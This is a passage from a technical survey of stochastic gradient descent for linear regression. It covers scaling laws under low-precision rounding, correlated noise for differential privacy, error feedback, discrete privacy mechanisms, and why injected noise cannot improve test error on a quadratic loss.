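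1/M_eff^(a−1) + 1/n_eff^((a−1)/a) + f

where M_eff is the effective model size, n_eff is the effective data size and f is a floor. Without rounding, M_eff = M, n_eff = n and f = 0. At a = 2, a model with 1,000 parameters and a million examples then has an error of about 0.001 from each of the first two terms, ignoring constants.

### Relative rounding

The theorem allows rounding of the inputs, the matrix S, the features, the weights, the predictions and the residuals. Let q_x, q_S and q_z be the error levels for the inputs, S and the features. Relative rounding leaves M_eff = M and gives

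n_eff = n [(1 + u) / (1 − f)^(1/a)]^(−a/(a−1))

with 1 + u = (1 + q_w)(1 + q_a)(1 + q_r)

and 1 − f = 1 / [(1 + q_x)(1 + q_S)(1 + q_z)]

Here u measures how much rounding amplifies the noise during training, and f measures how much it distorts the features. The outer exponent converts the extra noise into an equivalent loss of data. If rounding amplifies the noise by 10% without distorting the features, the effective amount of data falls to 1.1⁻², or about 83%, of the original at a = 2. At a = 1.5 it falls to 75%, because the error decreases more slowly with n and offsetting the noise therefore takes more data.

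These percentages are illustrations, because a bound that holds only up to a constant factor cannot establish a 17% loss. The formula also multiplies the error from directions that SGD has not yet learned by 1 + u, although unbiased rounding does not increase that error.

The floor f comes from the shrunken weights described earlier. Here the best weights shrink to 1 − f times their original size, which adds exactly ½f² times the mean squared prediction to the excess risk. The paper's lower bound also has a floor of order f², so the upper bound is too high for small f.

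A floating-point number has exponent bits, which set its scale, and mantissa bits, which hold its digits. With m mantissa bits, stochastic rounding has an average q of about 0.09 × 4^(−m) if the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The table gives examples for actual formats, with all six quantities in the same format and a = 2.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Error level q | Effective data | Permanent excess risk |
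|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0000055 | 99.995% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 3 | 0.0014 | 98.7% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 0.023 | 82% | 3.4 × 10⁻³ |

Ignoring constants, the permanent error exceeds 1/√n after about 85,000 examples in FP4 and about 5 billion in FP8. This calculation assumes that the exponent never runs out of range, which is unrealistic for FP4 because it can represent only eight non-negative values.

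### Fixed-step rounding and lost model size

Fixed-step rounding adds the same variance to every direction, so its effect depends on how that variance compares with the weakest direction, whose eigenvalue is about M^(−a). If only the features are rounded, at error level q, then u = 0 and

f = q / (M^(−a) + q)

M_eff = M [1 + f²/(1 − f)]^(−1/(a−1))

At a = 2 and q = 0.0001, the effective size is 67 for a model with 100 parameters and 10 for a model with 1,000. According to the bound, adding parameters eventually makes the model worse.

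The earlier shrinkage factor for independent features, λ_i/(λ_i + q), supports a milder conclusion. SGD keeps most of the signal in directions with eigenvalues well above q and loses most of it in those with eigenvalues well below q. At a = 2, the permanent excess risk approaches (π/8)√q, or about 0.39√q, as the number of dimensions grows. A full-precision model restricted to its J strongest directions has an error of about 1/(2J). At q = 0.0001, rounding therefore adds about as much error as cutting the model to its strongest 127 or so directions, however many it has. Each extra bit of precision divides q by four, which doubles the equivalent number of directions.

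Zhang and colleagues repeated their simulation at q = 0.01 with d = 50, 100, 200 and 400. Relative rounding preserved accuracy at every dimension, but the error with fixed-step rounding grew with d. The permanent error explains only a modest part of this growth, since the formula gives 0.030 at d = 50 and 0.038 at d = 400. Over the same range, the total variance that rounding adds to the features rises from 0.5 to 4, which makes the gradients noisier and lowers the largest stable step size.

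### Integer and floating-point bit-widths

Zhang and colleagues also use a power-law version of their bound to compare number formats. For d features without a sketch, rounding the features adds a permanent term of order

- q/(1 + q) with relative rounding
- d^a q/(1 + d^a q) with fixed-step rounding

An integer format with b bits has an error variance proportional to 4^(−b), and a floating-point format with m mantissa bits has one proportional to 4^(−m). The two terms are equal when 4^(−m) = d^a 4^(−b), which gives

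b = m + (a/2) log₂ d

For a = 2 and d = 1,024, an integer format needs 10 more bits than a floating-point format has mantissa bits, because the integer grid has to be fine enough for the weakest feature, whose standard deviation is 1,024 times smaller than that of the strongest. A floating-point format covers the same range with about four exponent bits. FP8, which has eight bits in total and three mantissa bits, would therefore match an integer format of about 13 bits, saving about five bits per stored value.

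The bound also overstates the gap, because it is much too loose for fixed-step rounding. On a fine grid, the shrinkage formula gives this rounding a permanent error of about q²d^(a+1)/(2(a + 1)), so the gap is about ((a + 1)/4) log₂ d bits, or 7.5 bits in this example. The gap disappears if the features are correlated and standardised to equal variance, for the reason given earlier.

### Lower bounds and simulations

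The lower bounds in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* confirm that both kinds of rounding reduce the effective data size and add a floor, but not that fixed-step rounding reduces the effective model size, since M appears in them unreduced. The paper describes this as a technical limitation of the proof, which cannot separate the error in weak directions from its dependence on M and n. The simple form of the lower bounds also holds only for certain combinations of M and n.

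The upper and lower bounds both assume that the covariance matrices of the rounded and unrounded features commute, so rounding can change the variance along each eigenvector but not the eigenvectors themselves. Fixed-step rounding of the finished features satisfies this assumption because it adds qI to the covariance, but fixed-step rounding of the inputs generally violates it because it adds qSSᵀ. The paper also proves an upper bound without the assumption, with an extra penalty related to the condition number of the feature covariance. The condition number is about M^a, or a million for M = 1,000 and a = 2.

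The simulations fitted a power law in M_eff and n_eff to the excess risk. All the fits explained more than 99% of its variation, and the exponents agreed closely with the theory:

| Spectrum | Exponent for model size: fitted (theory) | Exponent for data size: fitted (theory) |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | −0.50 (−0.50) | −0.34 (−0.33) |
| a = 2 | −1.01 (−1.00) | −0.50 (−0.50) |

However, the simulations used error levels of only 0.001 for relative rounding and 10⁻⁸ for fixed-step rounding. By the paper's formulas, relative rounding then removed less than 2% of the effective data, and fixed-step rounding removed less than 1% of the effective model size. The simulations therefore show that mild rounding leaves the exponents unchanged, but they barely test the predicted loss of model size.

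### Rounding each feature separately

The result M_eff = M depends on an idealised model of relative rounding, whereas real hardware rounds each feature separately. In the sketched model, every feature mixes all the inputs, so each has a variance of about Tr(H)/M. Separate rounding errors then add about q Tr(H)/M to every eigenvalue, as fixed-step rounding would. At a = 2, this added amount exceeds the smallest eigenvalue once M is above roughly 430 in FP8 or 27 in FP4.

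Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, analyse this more realistic kind of rounding. They round the features twice, independently, as in the double sampling described earlier. They use the "forward" copy to compute the prediction and multiply the residual by the "backward" copy. All other arithmetic is exact. The eigenvalues follow i^(−a), and the signal in direction i, λ_i(w⋆_i)², follows i^(−b) with 1 < b < a. The upper and lower bounds match up to constants, provided early rounding errors do not amplify later ones too much.

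Because the two copies have independent errors, the weights do not shrink and there is no fixed floor. The error of the averaged iterate can tend to zero at a fixed number of bits if M grows fast enough relative to the length of training. With a constant step size and fixed label noise, backward rounding alone adds an excess risk of order

(η/B) σ² q (ηK)^(1/a) / M

This agrees with the earlier recursion for isotropic noise, where s² is of order σ²q/(MB) and (ηK)^(1/a) is the number of eigenvalues above the cut-off. The error added by backward rounding therefore grows with training time and shrinks with model size.

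As a result, rounding can change how fast accuracy improves with computation. Wang and Mahoney choose the best M and training length for each compute budget. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, halving the excess risk takes the following increases in computation:

| Rounded copy of the features | Increase in computation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 64-fold |
| Forward only | 64-fold |
| Backward only | 128-fold |
| Both | 256-fold |

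More bits can restore the 64-fold figure, up to logarithmic factors. If training continues until ηK is of order M^a, the backward copy needs at least ((b − 1)/2) log₂ M bits and the two copies together need at least ((a − 1)/2) log₂ M, both up to a constant. Going from a thousand parameters to a million takes about 5 more bits in total, including about 2.5 for the backward copy.

Low precision can still give a lower error for the same amount of computation. In one simulation, rounding both copies to one mantissa bit lowered the error by 9.7%, because each step took less computation, which allowed a larger model and longer training. The comparison assumes that the computation per step falls linearly with the number of bits, rather than using measured hardware speeds. Some of these runs also trained for longer than the theorem allows, and their error fell faster with computation than the theorem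 predicts.

### Comparison with language models

Researchers fit similar laws to the test loss of language models. Without rounding, a common form is

A/M^α + A′/n^β + E

where M is the number of parameters, n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The laws differ in where they place the effect of rounding.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models, mostly with integer rounding in the forward pass only. They replace M by an effective number of parameters. For weights with P bits, it is

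M_eff = M (1 − e^(−P/γ))

with similar factors for the other rounded quantities. This resembles the linear theory for fixed-step rounding, but the match is only qualitative. In their fit, a given precision removes the same fraction of the parameters from every model. In linear regression, the lost fraction grows with M, because the rounding error sets a limit on how many directions SGD can learn.

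Kumar and colleagues' data do not clearly favour one form either. On held-out runs, modelling low precision as a reduction in effective parameters explained 82% of the variation, and modelling it as a reduction in effective data explained 74%. Allowing separate reductions in both explained 84% but required one more fitted constant. They chose the effective-parameter version for its simplicity.

For floating-point formats, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, fitted 358 runs with an added term of the form

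(n^β/M^α) × (a factor that shrinks with more exponent or mantissa bits)

*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* presents this as support for M_eff = M under relative rounding. The support is weak because the added term, unlike the floor f, grows with the amount of data, so beyond a critical amount more data makes the model worse. Under the fitted law, that amount is 27 trillion tokens for a billion-parameter model in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4, well beyond the 0.1 trillion used in the main experiments. The added term also contains the same factor 1/M^α as the model-size term, so Sun and colleagues can rewrite it as a loss of effective parameters.

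Wang and Mahoney's result for backward rounding is a closer match, since the accuracy loss there also rises with training and falls with model size. Sun and colleagues did include backward rounding of activations, the intermediate values that serve as features for the next layer, in their experiments. But they also rounded the weights, and rounded to nearest instead of stochastically.

More recent measurements suggest that rounding has all the effects in the linear law. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained 375 models with up to 0.9 billion parameters in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. In their law, forward rounding reduces the effective number of parameters, backward rounding reduces the effective number of tokens, and each adds a persistent error. They tested the law on these runs and on 84 published ones. Removing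 the persistent forward error term from the law tripled its squared prediction error on held-out runs, while removing the backward term raised it by only 9%.

This is good evidence for a persistent error, but not for the linear theory's sharp division between formats, because the law includes a loss of effective parameters even though all the formats are floating-point. Kim and colleagues also explain the persistent error differently, attributing it to biased gradients and to weights that oscillate between grid points. In their example, the loss is (w − ¼)² and the forward pass rounds w to the nearest whole number. The rounded weight keeps cycling through 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average loss of 3/16, although staying at 0 would give 1/16.

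The best choice of precision depends on whether there is a persistent error. Kumar and colleagues include no such term for training in low precision, and their fit puts the best precision at 7–8 bits for any compute budget, if the model and dataset can grow freely. *QuEST* (2025), which uses a method designed for very low precision, finds 4 bits slightly better than 3 and better than any higher precision. *QuEST* and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also model rounding as a loss of effective parameters.

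Kim and colleagues instead find that the best precision rises with the compute budget, because the other errors shrink with scale and the persistent one does not. If 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic are 1.8 and 3 times as fast as 16-bit, their law favours switching from 4 to 8 bits at about 10²⁰ operations for the forward pass and 5 × 10²² for the backward pass. However, the backward-pass estimate extrapolates to more than 200 times the computation of any run in their experiments. The linear results also favour more bits at larger scale, since a fixed error floor eventually dominates and Wang and Mahoney's bit requirement grows with log₂ M.

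## Can the noise be arranged so that it does less harm?

So far, the noise injected at each step has been independent of the noise at other steps. Correlating the noise across steps can reduce the harm at the same privacy level or with the same number of bits. A privacy mechanism can subtract part of the noise it added earlier, and a quantised algorithm can carry each rounding error into the next step. In both cases, successive errors cancel. Random rounding can also supply some of the privacy noise, but this reduces the added noise only slightly unless the rounding is coarse.

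### Subtracting earlier privacy noise

Suppose a mechanism draws independent Gaussian noise vₜ at each step but adds

ζₜ = vₜ − p vₜ₋₁

to the gradient, so that it takes back a fraction p of the previous draw. The noise added over a whole run then sums to the last draw plus (1 − p) times all the earlier ones. If p is close to 1, most of the noise cancels.

Taking noise back also weakens the privacy protection. At each step, someone who sees every noisy gradient can add p times the previous one to the current one, p² times the one before that, and so on. The only noise left in this sum is vₜ. A record's gradient appears at full size in the sum for the step that uses the record, at p times its size in the next step's sum, then at p² times, and so on. The squares of these factors add up to 1/(1 − p²), so each draw needs that many times the variance to give the same ρ.

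The exchange is still a good one. Pillutla and colleagues show that with p = 1 − 1/√K, the variance of the summed noise after K steps is about √K times that of one independent draw, instead of K times. For 10,000 steps, that is 100 instead of 10,000. (The averaged iterate depends on this sum, so it benefits too if the step size is small enough.)

### Estimating a mean

Choquette-Choo and colleagues work out the best cancellation for the simplest model, which predicts a single number w. The labels y lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is ½(w − y)². Only the y in the gradient w − y comes from the current record, so R = 1 is enough and nothing needs clipping. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − η. Under the convention that sets one record's gradient to zero, independent noise has variance R²/ρ² and adds about ηR²/(4ρ²) to the excess risk.

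With a fraction p taken back, summing the geometric series gives

(η²R²/2ρ²) · (1 − 2p(1 − η) + p²) / [(1 − (1 − η)²)(1 − p²)]

At η = 0.01 the best p is 0.87, which reduces the excess risk by a factor of seven.

A mechanism can do better by taking back a little of every earlier draw:

ζₜ = vₜ + β₁vₜ₋₁ + β₂vₜ₋₂ + …

Choquette-Choo and colleagues prove that the best coefficients are those in the power series of √(1 − (1 − η)x):

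β₁ = −(1 − η)/2,  β₂ = −(1 − η)²/8,  β₃ = −(1 − η)³/16,  …

These coefficients are all negative. Each draw of noise shifts the weight, and the gradient corrects only a fraction η of that shift per step, so it helps to subtract part of the draw in later steps. The coefficients add up to −(1 − √η). At η = 0.01, the mechanism therefore eventually subtracts 90% of each draw, and the gradient corrects the rest.

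The square root comes from a compromise between accuracy and privacy. Split the noise into slow and fast oscillations, and let |B|² be its strength at frequency ω. SGD smooths out fast oscillations but accumulates slow ones, in proportion to 1/|D|² with D = 1 − (1 − η)e^(iω). The privacy requirement multiplies the noise variance by the average of 1/|B|² over all frequencies, so it penalises noise that is very weak at any frequency. The excess risk is therefore

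(η²R²/2ρ²) · average(1/|B|²) · average(|B|²/|D|²)

The product of the two averages is smallest when |B|² = |D|, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The minimum excess risk is about η² ln²(8/η)R²/(2π²ρ²) for small η.

The table compares the three kinds of noise for η = 0.01 and R = ρ = 1.

| Noise | Variance of each draw | Excess risk from privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 87% of the previous draw taken back | 4.0 | 0.00035 |
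| Best coefficients | 2.1 | 0.00023 |

None of this affects the sampling noise, which still adds ησ²/4.

### Why the gain is largest in weak directions

In linear regression, a single set of coefficients has to serve every eigenvalue. Choquette-Choo and colleagues keep the same formula but replace η in the coefficients by a damping rate ν of at most ηλ_min. For Gaussian features, a small constant step size and an unlimited run, they prove the following, up to constant factors:

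| Noise | Excess risk from privacy noise |
|---|---|
| Independent | ηR²d/ρ² |
| Correlated, with damping rate ν | at most η²R² Tr(H) ln²(1/ν)/ρ² |
| Any fixed coefficients with a finite sum of absolute values | at least η²R² Tr(H)/ρ² |

If the largest eigenvalue is 1, Tr(H) equals the effective dimension d_eff = Tr(H)/λ_max. Correlated noise therefore replaces ηd with η²d_eff, up to a logarithmic factor, and no other fixed pattern of coefficients can do much better.

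The improvement from d to d_eff comes from the weak directions. With independent noise, as shown earlier, every direction adds the same amount to the last iterate's excess risk. The accumulated noise in a direction grows only logarithmically as λ falls when the noise is correlated, so the excess risk from that direction falls nearly in proportion to λ.

The variance of each draw has to increase too, but only in proportion to ln(1/ν). A pattern that subtracts 1 − ν of the previous draw and nothing else needs a larger variance, proportional to 1/ν, and gives an error near the geometric mean of the first and last rows. With no damping, the required variance grows without limit as the run gets longer.

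Pillutla and colleagues illustrate the effective dimension with two directions whose eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.04, so that d_eff is 1.03 although d is 2. For η = 0.01, R = ρ = 1 and ν = 0.0004, the recursion gives:

| Direction | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue 1.2 | 0.0025 | 0.00035 |
| Eigenvalue 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.00002 |
| Total | 0.0050 | 0.00037 |

Each draw of the correlated noise has 3.2 times the variance of independent noise, but the total error is 13 times smaller. The error is 7 times smaller in the strong direction and about 125 times smaller in the weak one.

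In simulations with up to 128 features, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that the error under correlated noise grew as η^2.03 and as the effective dimension to the power 0.94. These exponents are close to the theoretical values of 2 and 1.

### Short runs, clipping and random batches

The theorem gives the level at which the error settles. With independent noise, the error takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to reach that level. Suppose one eigenvalue is 1 and the other 999 are 0.001, with η = 0.01 and R = ρ = 1. In the long run, independent noise adds 2.5 to the excess risk and correlated noise adds 0.0014. After 10,000 steps, independent noise has added only about 0.46, so the long-run figures overstate the advantage of correlated noise at that point, though it is still large.

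The theorem also leaves out clipping and sets the noise as if no gradient were longer than R, so the algorithm it analyses is not private. Choquette-Choo and colleagues close this gap for finite runs by setting the threshold so high that clipping almost never happens. With λ_max = 1, condition number κ and one pass at batch size 1, the main privacy terms due to label noise are then, up to logarithms,

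- κ d_eff d σ²/(ρ²n) for independent noise
- κ² d_eff² σ²/(ρ²n²) for correlated noise

For equal eigenvalues, the second is σ²d²/(ρ²n²), the best possible rate. This rate holds at batch size 1 even if someone publishes the weights after every step, whereas independent noise would need large batches. But the proof requires n to be at least of order κ²d_eff²d/ρ². With 100 equal eigenvalues and ρ = 1, this means about a million examples, far more than the algorithms in the section on the cost of privacy need.

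For general convex losses, the one-pass guarantees are weaker. Pillutla and colleagues give a bound of order d^(1/4)/√(εn) for correlated noise, which improves to 1/√n + √d/(εn) when some model fits the data perfectly. They present the linear-regression result only for the long run and without clipping.

An advantage of independent noise is that it combines easily with random batches. When privacy is strict, random selection hides so much that independent noise can do better than correlated noise. In experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues on CIFAR-10 images, correlated noise without random batches was more accurate than DP-SGD with random batches only from about ε = 4 upwards, where it reached 63.0% against 62.0%.

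Correlated noise can be combined with random sampling if each record's influence on the correlated output lasts at most b steps. Pillutla and colleagues divide the data into b blocks and draw each random batch from the next block in turn, so the influences of two uses of a record never overlap. This gives the same privacy as DP-SGD with K/b steps and a sampling probability of bB/n. It raises ρ by a factor of √b under the large-z formula ρ = q√K/z, so correlating the noise over more steps loses some of the protection from sampling.

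Memory is also a constraint, because the best coefficients use every past noise draw and each draw is as large as the model. *DP-λCGD* (2026) correlates noise only between neighbouring steps and needs essentially no more memory than DP-SGD. In its experiments, it outperformed DP-SGD and was competitive with methods that correlate noise across many more steps.

### Carrying rounding errors forward

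Rounding errors can cancel in the same way. The technique is called error feedback, and for a rounded gradient it works as follows:

1. Add the stored error from the previous step to the new gradient.
2. Round the sum and use the result to update the weights.
3. Store the difference between the sum and its rounded value.

If δₜ is the rounding error at step t, the update uses

gₜ + δₜ − δₜ₋₁

This is the privacy scheme with p = 1. Under privacy, full cancellation would require noise that grows without limit. Rounding doesn't have to protect privacy, so it can cancel each error completely without making the next one larger, at least on a fixed grid.

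On a quadratic loss, let q be the variance of the rounding error in each coordinate. In a long run with small ηλ, the recursion gives the following excess risk from rounding:

| | Last iterate | Averaged iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | ηqd/4 | q Tr(H⁻¹)/(2K) |
| With feedback | η²q Tr(H)/2 | ηqd/(4K²) |

Feedback reduces the last iterate's error from ηd to η²Tr(H). Correlated privacy noise gives the same improvement, but with an extra logarithmic factor. The averaged iterate improves even more because the errors in the sum cancel in pairs. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, with η = 0.1, q = 0.01 and K = 100,000, feedback reduces the last iterate's error from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The averaged iterate's error falls from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from the extra sampling noise that rounding causes.

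Feedback also makes biased rounding safer. If rounding adds the same error at every step, δₜ − δₜ₋₁ is zero from the second step onwards, so the error does not permanently shift the weights. But feedback cannot correct for rounding in the features, because squared errors do not cancel from one step to the next.

### What theory covers for least squares

Error feedback is less reliable with coarse gradient compression, because the compression error grows with the vector being compressed. Adding the stored error makes that vector longer, which makes the next error larger. If the squared length of the compression error is ω times that of its input, full feedback keeps the stored error bounded only when ω is below 1. The simplest version of QSGD has ω = √d for d features, so ω is 10 with 100 features.

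*Error Compensated Quantized SGD and its Applications to Large-scale Distributed Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) solves this by adding back only a fraction α of the accumulated error at each step. The stored error stays bounded if α is below 2/(1 + ω), or 0.18 for ω = 10. The errors still cancel, but over about 1/α steps. In the paper's neural-network tests, values of α from 0.01 to 0.1 worked about equally well, and training failed at 0.15.

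For a quadratic loss whose smallest curvature is positive, they bound the expected squared distance between the weights and the optimum. The terms for the starting error and the sampling noise are the same as for QSGD. The contribution of a rounding error, relative to its contribution under QSGD, tends to zero as the error gets older. This confirms the cancellation, but the bound assumes gradients of limited length and doesn't show how the excess risk depends on each eigenvalue. Error feedback seems to have no published results as sharp as those for independent rounding noise.

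Wu and colleagues also tested linear regression on YearPredictionMSD, a dataset with 90 features. Full-precision SGD reached a loss of 4,990, QSGD 5,110 and their feedback method 5,000. Both compressed methods sent about 24 times fewer bits than full-precision SGD. On synthetic data with 256 to 1,024 features, the feedback method brought the weights closer to the optimum than QSGD did.

### Feedback without a master copy

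Error feedback is more valuable when the algorithm stores only rounded weights. Without feedback, rounding errors of constant variance q_w add q_w d/(4η) to the last iterate's excess risk, as before. With full feedback, they add about q_w Tr(H)/2 at any small step size. For q_w = 0.0001 and the same two eigenvalues, feedback lowers the added risk from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ at η = 0.1, and from 0.05 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ at η = 0.001.

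Storing the error would normally take as much memory as the master copy that it replaces. Kahan summation, mentioned earlier, accepts some of this cost by keeping the error in 16 bits. Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, avoid it by hiding the error in the momentum, a running average of past gradients that many optimisers store anyway. If the average keeps a fraction m of its old value at each step, they add

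(1/η)(1 − 1/m) × (weights before rounding − weights after rounding)

to it. The next step then restores a fraction 1 − m of the movement lost to rounding, the one after restores m(1 − m), and so on until all of it has returned. At m = 0.9 these fractions are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on.

Nikdan and colleagues prove that the error from rounding stays bounded as η shrinks. The bound is about 1/(1 − m²) times the best level achievable with master weights, or 5.3 times at m = 0.9. They also give a quadratic example where this bound is tight up to a constant and where training without feedback has an error proportional to 1/η. Their theorem assumes exact gradients of bounded length, so it covers least squares only while the weights stay in a bounded region. In language-model training with 8-bit weights, the method nearly matched runs that kept master weights.

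### When is random rounding private?

Rounding to nearest adds no privacy, because it is deterministic. Ordinary stochastic rounding is random but not private either. On a grid of whole numbers, 0.3 becomes 0 or 1, and 1.3 becomes 1 or 2. An output of 2 therefore rules out 0.3. A number already on the grid gets no randomness. QSGD has a further problem because its grid depends on the data. It sends the gradient's exact length, and a coordinate of zero always stays zero.

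For rounding to be private by itself, every output must be reasonably likely for every possible input. One way to achieve this is to place the grid points well outside the range of the data. Suppose a gradient coordinate g lies between −R and R, and the algorithm sends A with probability ½ + g/(2A) and −A otherwise. The average output is g, so the rounding is unbiased. The probability of a given output changes by a factor of at most (A + R)/(A − R) between any two inputs, which gives

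ε = ln[(A + R)/(A − R)],  variance = A² − g²

At A = R, this is ordinary stochastic rounding between the two ends of the range, and ε is infinite. At A = 2R, ε is about 1.1 and the variance is close to 4R². The same randomness does the rounding and protects the record.

### Discrete noise

Other mechanisms produce noise on a grid, which suits machines that exchange integers. Three common choices are

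- **Binomial noise.** Toss N fair coins, subtract N/2 from the number of heads, and add the result to an integer. The variance is N/4, and the distribution is close to Gaussian for large N. Because the noise has a largest possible value, an extreme output can expose a record, so the guarantee needs a small δ.
- **Discrete Gaussian noise.** Add the integer k with probability proportional to e^(−k²/(2s²)). Every integer is possible, and the guarantee is the same as for ordinary Gaussian noise, ρ = Δ/s, when one record can change the integer vector by a length of at most Δ.
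- **The Poisson-binomial mechanism.** Each participant tosses m coins that land heads with probability ½ + θg/R, where θ is below ½, and sends the number of heads. A server that sees only the total can then estimate the sum of the gradients.

The first two need integers, so the algorithm has to round the gradient before adding noise. Rounding can lengthen a clipped gradient and so increase Δ. With R = 1, 10,000 coordinates and a grid spacing of 0.01, Δ could rise from 1 to nearly 2 in the worst case, which would require nearly four times the noise variance. A finer grid reduces this increase but takes more bits.

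The Poisson-binomial mechanism has no separate rounding step. With one coin per participant, it is the two-point scheme above with A = R/(2θ). For a batch of B participants, the estimated sum has variance of about BR²/(4θ²m) per coordinate. Changing one participant's value from −R to R shifts the expected total by 2θm heads, and the total has a standard deviation of about √(Bm)/2. If the number of tosses is large enough for the total to be nearly Gaussian, this gives

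ρ ≈ 4θ√(m/B)

for one coordinate, and the squares of ρ add up over coordinates. Gaussian noise of the same variance would give the same ρ, so the mechanism loses almost nothing by sending small integers. With B = 1,000, m = 16 and θ = ¼, each participant sends a number from 0 to 16, which takes five bits, and ρ is about 0.13.

### Random rounding of the weights

Feng and Venkitasubramaniam (2024), in *RQP-SGD*, apply random rounding to the weights instead. After a DP-SGD step, their method moves each weight to the nearest of 16 grid points with some probability, say 90%, and otherwise to one of the other 15 at random. These jumps are meant to provide part of the privacy, so that the gradient needs less Gaussian noise. Their bound on the training loss for convex problems contains a rounding error and a noise error. Fewer jumps reduce the rounding error but require more Gaussian noise, which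 increases the noise error.

They tested the method on classification with ε = 1. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | Tumour data, support vector machine | Tumour data, logistic regression | MNIST, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD without rounding | 96.5% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| DP-SGD with rounding to nearest | 69.7% | 94.3% | 84.3% |
| Random rounding | 94.7% | 95.2% | 84.8% |

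The reported gain of "35.84%" is the relative difference between accuracies of 69.7% and 94.7%. It comes from a single case in which the baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The other two gains are below one percentage point. The privacy budgets also differ, since δ is 0 for random rounding and 10⁻⁷ for the baselines.

The theory behind the method has weaknesses too. The privacy proof appears to bound the probabilities for only one weight, but each step releases all of them, so with 30 weights the true ε could be up to 30 times as large. The jumps are also biased and pull the weights towards zero at every step, because with 16 levels and a 90% chance of choosing the nearest, the average result is only 89% of the nearest grid value. The results do not carry over directly to linear regression, because they assume bounded gradients, and those of squared loss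 are unbounded.

### Do the variances simply add?

The variances of the privacy noise and the rounding error add if the algorithm adds Gaussian noise of variance s² to a gradient and then applies unbiased rounding with variance q. The rounding error averages to zero whatever the noisy value is, so the total variance is s² + q, and the two sources together contribute (s² + q)Tr(H⁻¹)/(2K) to the averaged iterate's excess risk. Only s² counts towards the privacy guarantee, because processing an already private value cannot weaken its protection.

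Rounding adds little variance to the privacy noise on any reasonable grid. Stochastic rounding with spacing Δ has an average variance of Δ²/6. If the spacing equals the standard deviation of the privacy noise, rounding raises the total variance by 17%. If the spacing is a quarter of that, the increase is 1%. Making such rounding count towards privacy would therefore gain little.

In other arrangements, quantisation error and privacy noise interact. The error from relative rounding grows with the privacy noise. Rounding before adding noise, as the discrete mechanisms do, can increase the amount of noise needed. The Poisson-binomial mechanism has only one variance, because the same coin tosses both quantise the gradient and make it private.

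The order of operations also matters for error feedback. Feedback applied after the privacy noise uses only values that are already privatised, so it cancels most of the rounding error without weakening privacy. Applying it to the raw gradients instead carries part of each record's gradient into later steps, so noise calibrated for a single use of the record is no longer enough to protect it.

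## Can added noise improve generalisation?

In a linear model with squared loss, injected noise that averages to zero provably cannot lower the expected test error. The reported benefits of noise come from settings that break one of these conditions: noise on the features, clipping, or a model whose predictions are not linear in the trained parameters.

### Why noise cannot help on a quadratic loss

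Fix the training data and the order of the batches. One SGD step with injected noise ζₜ is then

wₜ₊₁ = Aₜwₜ + bₜ − ηζₜ

with Aₜ = I − (η/B) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and bₜ = (η/B) Σ yᵢxᵢ. Neither Aₜ nor bₜ depends on the weights or the injected noise. Let mₜ be the average of wₜ over the injected noise. Since ζₜ averages to zero whatever happened before,

mₜ₊₁ = Aₜmₜ + bₜ

This is the run without injected noise. The test loss is quadratic, so

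E[L(w_K)] = L(m_K) + ½ Tr(H Cov(w_K))

The first term is the test loss of the noise-free run, and the second cannot be negative. The same argument works for averaged weights and for any number of passes over the data. It has four conditions:

- The gradient is linear in the weights. This excludes clipping and neural networks.
- The noise averages to zero at each step, given everything that came before. Gaussian privacy noise qualifies, as do random errors added to the labels and unbiased rounding of predictions, residuals, weights or gradients.
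- The noise does not enter Aₜ, which excludes noise on the features.
- Both runs use the same step sizes and stopping time, fixed in advance.

Tuning the noisy and noise-free runs separately doesn't give the noisy run an advantage, because the noise-free run does at least as well at the noisy run's best settings. Picking the best of several noisy runs on validation data could help, but only by selecting a run whose noise happened to reduce the error.

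Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, apply the same reasoning to the noise from sampling batches. They compare SGD on least squares with full-batch gradient descent and show that sampling noise never improves the expected test loss in high dimensions, so SGD overfits whenever full-batch gradient descent does. For a diffusion with bounded noise, the result holds for any convex test loss, even if the test data come from a different distribution.

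They also explain why experiments can suggest otherwise. SGD often needs far fewer passes than full-batch methods, so it can have the lower test error when the computing budget runs out. For example, if there are 1,000 examples and XᵀX has one eigenvalue of 100 and 900 eigenvalues of 1, their formula implies that SGD needs about a tenth as many passes as full-batch gradient descent with momentum. This speed advantage would disappear if both methods ran to convergence.

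Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that, for linear models with isotropic Gaussian noise, a larger noise variance never gives a lower expected loss. They also tested whether this holds for neural networks by varying the batch size when training image models and a small language model. When the data were rarely or never repeated, larger batches gave a lower loss at every step count. When the same data were repeated many times, small batches gave a higher loss early in training but a lower loss by the end. Linear theory predicts the first result but not the second, because it implies that noise doesn't help on repeated data either. The benefit of sampling noise on repeated data must therefore depend on the networks being non-linear.

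### Feature noise as a ridge penalty

Suppose that SGD sees x + δ instead of x, where δ has mean zero for any given example and covariance D. The cross terms vanish, and the expected loss becomes

½ E[(y − ⟨w, x + δ⟩)²] = L(w) + ½ wᵀDw

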